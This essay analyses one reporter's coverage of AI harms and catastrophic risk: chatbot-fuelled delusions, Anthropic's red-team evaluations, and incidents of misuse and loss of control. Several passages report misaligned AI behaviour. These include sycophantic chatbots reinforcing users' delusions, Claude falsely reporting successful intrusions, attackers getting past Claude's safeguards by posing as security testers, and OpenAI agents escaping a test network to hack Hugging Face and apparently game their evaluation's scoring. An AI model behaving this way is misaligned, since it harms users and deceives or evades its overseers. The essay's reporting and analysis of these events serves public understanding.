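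As evidence of harm, the article cites the 13 lawsuits against OpenAI that a California judge had just consolidated. Consolidation lets a court handle similar cases together and doesn't mean the claims are true. The article also cites about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions collected by the Human Line Project, a support group. Most involved GPT-4o, which was the standard ChatGPT model for more than a year and so would probably account for most of the cases even if it were no worse than its rivals. The group had 59 cases in August 2025 and has since heard from more than 400 people, according to CBS News. Part of that growth must come from the group becoming better known.

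### The adult-mode article

In March 2026, the Journal reported on OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" that would allow erotic chats. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* credits the Journal without naming its reporters, so the story may not be Schechner's, though it fits the same line of coverage. OpenAI's well-being advisers had unanimously objected in January, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The company's age-detection system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, as many as 12 million of the roughly 100 million minors who use ChatGPT each week could gain access to erotic chats.

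OpenAI told the Journal it still believed in "treating adults like adults", as Futurism reported, but that getting the experience right would take more time. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The story may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI had already postponed the launch in early March. The harm was still only predicted, so the story relied on warnings from advisers and staff, whereas the other articles describe injured users.

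### A shared frame and three objections

The August, December and February articles use much the same elements in different proportions: users' stories, clinicians, a striking number and a reply from the company. In Entman's terms, the problem is a user losing touch with reality, and the main cause is a product that its maker designed to please. Regulators are prominent in the European coverage but don't appear in the GPT-4o article, where the pressure on OpenAI comes from lawyers, support groups and its own customers.

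One objection is that the users were vulnerable to begin with. The Journal partly accepts this in its award entry, which describes psychologically vulnerable people as the most likely to be drawn in. The best evidence so far comes from Julia Sheffield and her colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, who searched the records of almost 216,000 psychiatric patients. They found 28 whose psychotic symptoms had worsened with chatbot use, according to Lishchuk (2026), in *Patients with AI psychosis were most often experiencing psychosis for the first time*, a report in the Russian science magazine N + 1. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and had set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

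However, 17 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among psychotic patients who used chatbots for harmless things such as recipes. Dolan (2026) emphasised this finding in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*. Someone at the start of an illness can have symptoms but no diagnosis, so neither the user nor the family knows to be careful. The share may also be higher because doctors probably ask more about a patient's life at a first episode and so hear about more chatbot use.

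Findings from outside hospitals differ. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a survey that analysed 185 accounts from users and people who knew them, found earlier mental illness in 32.4% of cases and earlier psychosis in only 5.9%. People had volunteered these accounts, and almost half were second-hand, including some from former partners, so an old illness could easily have gone unmentioned. A user's vulnerability also doesn't settle who is responsible, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can be certain that some of them are ill.

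In theory, even a perfectly rational user could be at risk. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires while talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The chatbot can keep supplying evidence for whatever the user already suspects, and the user becomes increasingly confident of something false. Varying only the sycophancy showed that it caused the spiral in the model. A simulation can't show how often this happens to real people, who also sleep, talk to friends and lose interest in a conversation.

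The objection about causation is harder to answer. *Characterizing the spiral*, a June 2026 review, concluded that no reported case had established that a chatbot caused someone's delusions. The most direct test on real conversations is *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which studied more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who, unlike the users in the Journal's logs, had given their consent. The researchers tested whether a chatbot's earlier delusional messages helped predict the user's next one, beyond what the user's own messages already predicted.

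Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier messages had the largest influence, on its own later ones, and this tended to keep a delusion going once it had appeared. These findings fit the Journal's account of long chats well. But all 19 people in the study came through a support group or media contacts, and there was no comparison group. A user whose illness is getting worse for other reasons will also send more delusional messages as the weeks pass, and the statistics can't fully separate that from the chatbot's influence. An experiment could, but it would mean deliberately exposing people to a chatbot that might make them ill.

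The evidence that ChatGPT gives poor replies is stronger than the evidence of how it affects users. A *JAMA Psychiatry* study, reported by Psychiatric News, found that every version of ChatGPT the researchers tested gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic prompts too often for clinical or public health use. This supports the *Wall Street Journal*'s focus on chatbot design, even if no particular user's illness can yet be blamed on that design.

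Near the end of the GPT-4o article, unnamed users raise the charge of moral panic, comparing criticism of the model to earlier claims that video games cause violence. No researcher argues their side, so the objection gets less attention than the lawsuits. The Vanderbilt figures give it some support, because 28 patients out of 216,000 is about one in 7,700, even among people already in psychiatric care. The records miss cases, but they don't suggest an epidemic.

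The comparison with video games is weaker because a chatbot, unlike a game, replies to each belief its user expresses and may agree with it. AI can also supply material for delusions without necessarily causing them, as radio and television have long done. Besides the 28 patients whose symptoms had worsened with chatbot use, Sheffield's team found another 28 who had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot.

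## Catastrophic risk and its weight beside other harms

In December 2024, before any of his delusion stories appeared, Schechner profiled Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in *Their Job Is to Push Computers Toward AI Doom*. The team's 11 members, led by Logan Graham, test whether a new model could help cause a catastrophe. The profile is about possible future harm, whereas the users in the delusion stories had already been harmed. No other article known to carry Schechner's byline has catastrophic risk as its main subject.

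### Thousands of tests in a month

The profile opens with a hacking test. Newton Cheng, who ran the team's cybersecurity work, started a thousand copies of an AI program and told each to break into a simulated computer or website and steal data. In October 2024 the team ran thousands of evaluations on Anthropic's latest model. They covered hacking, help with biological weapons, and the model's ability to act on its own, for example by reprogramming or copying itself.

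This kind of evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not it would normally agree to do it. Testers pick tasks that resemble steps towards a real attack and decide in advance what level of performance would worry them. Anthropic has promised stronger safeguards for any model that reaches that level. A poor result is only partly reassuring, because the model may have failed due to bad instructions or too few tools. The test can also overstate the danger, because a simulated website has no security staff who might notice the break-in.

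By giving the tests so much space, Schechner treats the danger as plausible enough to be worth measuring. He also points out who does the measuring. According to the summary under the headline, it is "largely up to companies" to test whether their AI is capable of superhuman harm. No binding American rule required such tests at the time. On Bluesky, Schechner reposted a comment that raised both points, with the questions of how AI companies make sure their technology can't kill everyone and whether the public should trust them to do it without oversight.

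Much of the worry about catastrophe in the profile comes from inside Anthropic. The sceptics include safety advocates, who doubt that companies in such a competitive industry will hold themselves to account. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, doubted the danger itself. Two months earlier he had told the Journal's technology columnist Christopher Mims that fears of AI threatening humanity were nonsense, because language models lack abilities that even a cat has, such as planning. Even if he is right about those limits, the tests would still be useful, because a program that plans poorly may still help someone break into a computer.

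The implied remedy is testing or supervision by someone other than the developer. Anthropic let British and American government institutes test that autumn's model before release, but it could have refused. The AI Act's requirement that developers assess such dangers did not yet apply.

Letting companies test their own models has practical advantages. Anthropic's staff can examine a model long before outsiders can, and they know how to bring out its full abilities. But a company has a commercial incentive not to find its model too dangerous, because it would then have to delay the product while its rivals sell theirs. The user-harm stories have a similar weakness, because OpenAI supplied their estimate of how many ChatGPT users may be psychotic or manic.

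Anthropic could also gain from alarming results, which make a model sound powerful and the company that looked for them sound responsible. Fortune's *Anthropic red team pushes AI models into the danger zone* (2025) reported that the red team was in Anthropic's policy division, under co-founder Jack Clark, and was explicitly tasked with publicising its findings. The company's other safety and security teams worked under the technical leadership. The article appeared nine months after Schechner's profile, and the arrangement may have been newer than the profile. Still, a reporter watching a company's tests sees what the company is willing to show, so the profile needed the outside doubts about self-policing.

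### Two alarming headlines

The profile also ran as *The AI Researchers Pushing Computers to Launch Nightmare Scenarios*. Both headlines make the researchers look reckless. "Toward AI Doom" presents work meant to prevent a disaster as a step towards one, and "Launch" suggests that the computers set off something real, when Cheng's programs were attacking simulations. Schechner made the purpose clearer in a post about the article, writing that the team pushes models to do catastrophic things "in order to stop them before it's too late".

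"Doom" is the less accurate description, because in arguments about AI it usually means human extinction. "Nightmare scenarios" is closer to what the team tested for, because it can include a huge cyberattack or an epidemic that most people would survive. Neither headline mentions that companies largely judge their own models. That first appears in the standfirst, so someone who saw only a headline on social media would miss half of the article's argument.

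### Misuse, loss of control and extinction

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people either use very powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. In misuse, a person wants to do harm and the AI supplies the skill. Loss of control means an AI system pursues something its operators don't want and can't easily stop. Either path could lead to extinction, though most versions of both would fall far short of it.

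The profile is mostly about misuse. The hacking tests show what a criminal could do with the model, and the biology tests show what a terrorist could learn from it. Only the tests of whether a model can reprogram or copy itself are about loss of control. The profile's example of a biological weapon kills a million people, or about one person in 8,000, which is far short of the extinction implied by "kill us all" in the comment that Schechner reposted.

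The Wall Street Journal podcast *How Anthropic pushes AI to its limits in the name of safety*, with Schechner as its guest, frames the subject even more narrowly. Its introduction presents the team as a guard against "bad actors" who might use AI to take over computers or create bioweapons. Someone who heard only the introduction would assume that the danger always starts with a person.

The two paths need different remedies. A company can limit misuse by refusing dangerous requests and closing the accounts of customers who make them. Those steps do little to stop a model that acts against the company itself, so the company also needs secure test environments and a reliable way to shut the model down.

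By September 2026, some Anthropic researchers were warning publicly that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Axios reported that one of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". The 2024 profile also came from Anthropic's laboratories, but its examples were much more modest.

### Real targets

Eleven months after the profile, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude in much the way the red team had tested. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported that the campaign targeted roughly 30 companies and governments that September. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that 80% to 90% of the work was automated and that as many as four intrusions succeeded. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to run legitimate security tests.

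Klein said Claude sometimes reported getting into a system when it hadn't, so people had to check its work. The same caution applies to simulated tests, because a model's report of success isn't enough to show that an attack worked.

Most of the account came from Anthropic, including its confidence that the Chinese state was behind the campaign. A Chinese embassy spokesman said that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using the issue to smear China. The only outside expert quoted, Steven Adair of the security firm Volexity, was describing a different campaign. Near the end, Graham worries that "we maybe lose this race" unless defenders gain a large and permanent advantage. The remedy is therefore better AI for defenders, which Anthropic was trying to build. The harm was serious but far from catastrophic, since it was limited to espionage against a handful of organisations.

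Loss of control also led to a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a research network and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OODA Loop's *How the Futuristic Hack by Rogue OpenAI Models Unfolded* reproduces the opening of the Journal's account, which compares the agents to high-school students hacking a textbook company to cheat on their final exam. The account then turns to Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's co-founder, who sensed that something was wrong. The agents had apparently been active on the internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

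The comparison makes a strange event easy to follow, but it may be slightly inaccurate. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the hack, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. They were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, broadly the kind Schechner had watched in 2024. The headline about launching nightmare scenarios now looks less exaggerated than it did at the time, because a test meant to reveal a danger became dangerous itself.

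Schechner's byline is not confirmed on either of these stories or on the March 2026 report on ChatGPT's adult mode, so a count of his work should exclude all three.

### One article in ten

The table lists the ten AI articles attributed to Schechner, alone or with colleagues. It leaves out the story on Meta's privacy fine, which wasn't about AI, and his podcast and radio appearances. "Absent" means catastrophic risk does not appear in the headline, the opening or the passages other outlets quoted. A long article marked "absent" could still mention it in passing.

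| Date | Subject | Main harm | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Microsoft's plans for OpenAI's tools | None | Absent |
| April 2023 | Draft AI Act and copyright | Unacknowledged use of creative work | Absent |
| February 2024 | Mistral | None | Absent |
| May 2024 | News Corp's licence with OpenAI | None | Absent |
| December 2024 | Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Central |
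| February 2025 | Nuclear power for AI in France | None | Absent |
| Spring 2025 | Schechner's own use of ChatGPT | Loss of mental skills | Absent |
| August 2025 | Shared ChatGPT logs | Delusions | Absent |
| December 2025 | Psychiatric patients who used chatbots | Psychosis | Absent |
| February 2026 | Retirement of GPT-4o | Delusions, dependence, suicide | Absent |

Catastrophic risk is central to one of the ten articles and absent from the other nine. Of those nine, four are about harm to users, one is about harm to creators, and four are business stories that do not focus on harm.

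These totals could easily change. If Schechner wrote or co-wrote the report on Chinese hackers, there would be 11 articles, with catastrophic risk central to one and mentioned in another. The sample is incomplete and may favour prominent stories over routine business reports. Adding more routine reports would lower both the share of articles about catastrophe and the share about delusions. The gap between four articles and one is also too small to show a settled preference, especially as three of the four came from one continuing investigation.

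The count also does not measure how seriously Schechner takes a danger, because a long profile reported inside a laboratory counts the same as a short item about a business deal.

### Why catastrophe is rare in the coverage

Schechner reports from Paris, which helps explain the stories in the table on the draft AI Act, Mistral and French nuclear power. It explains little about the rest, since the red team works in San Francisco and most of the delusion series has no particular connection with Europe. European regulation could even have led Schechner towards catastrophic risk, because the AI Act covers some of the dangers the red team tests for.

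The need for documents and identifiable victims has more support in the articles. The delusion series relies on chat transcripts, doctors' accounts of their patients and lawsuits. Schechner's Bluesky profile also asks people to send him tips and documents, but many investigative reporters do the same, so the request is only modest evidence of what he chooses to cover.

When a catastrophe hasn't happened, there are no patients or plaintiffs to write about, and a reporter can quote someone who puts its probability at 1% but can't check the number. A 1% chance of an event that kills a million people is an average loss of 10,000 lives, far more than all the deaths in the lawsuits against OpenAI, but that calculation depends on the unverifiable 1%. The red-team profile avoided this problem by describing tests that were taking place. The Journal's story on the Hugging Face hack also avoided it,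 because the hack had a date, a victim and a witness.

Other Journal reporters were also covering the most dangerous systems by 2026. When Anthropic's Mythos model began finding software bugs at an unprecedented rate, Robert McMillan explained the danger in The Wall Street Journal's podcast episode *Cybersecurity Braces for AI ‘Bugmaggedon’* (2026). Amrith Ramkumar explained the danger posed by the escaped agents in a video, *How OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI Models Went Rogue*. These appearances suggest that a reader who follows only Schechner will miss much of what the Journal published on catastrophic risk. However, a podcast appearance doesn't prove that someone is the paper's main reporter on a subject, and Schechner had himself been the paper's guest on the red team.

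News judgment is the hardest explanation to test because it can account for almost any choice, but the dates give it some support. Schechner's run of delusion stories began in August 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already changing their chatbots in response to the problem, and continued as lawsuits accumulated. The latest article in the table appeared in February 2026. The Hugging Face hack came five months later, and the warnings from Anthropic's researchers came two months after that, when Axios described fears of AI doom as "breaking into the mainstream", so a table that ended in December 2026 might look quite different.
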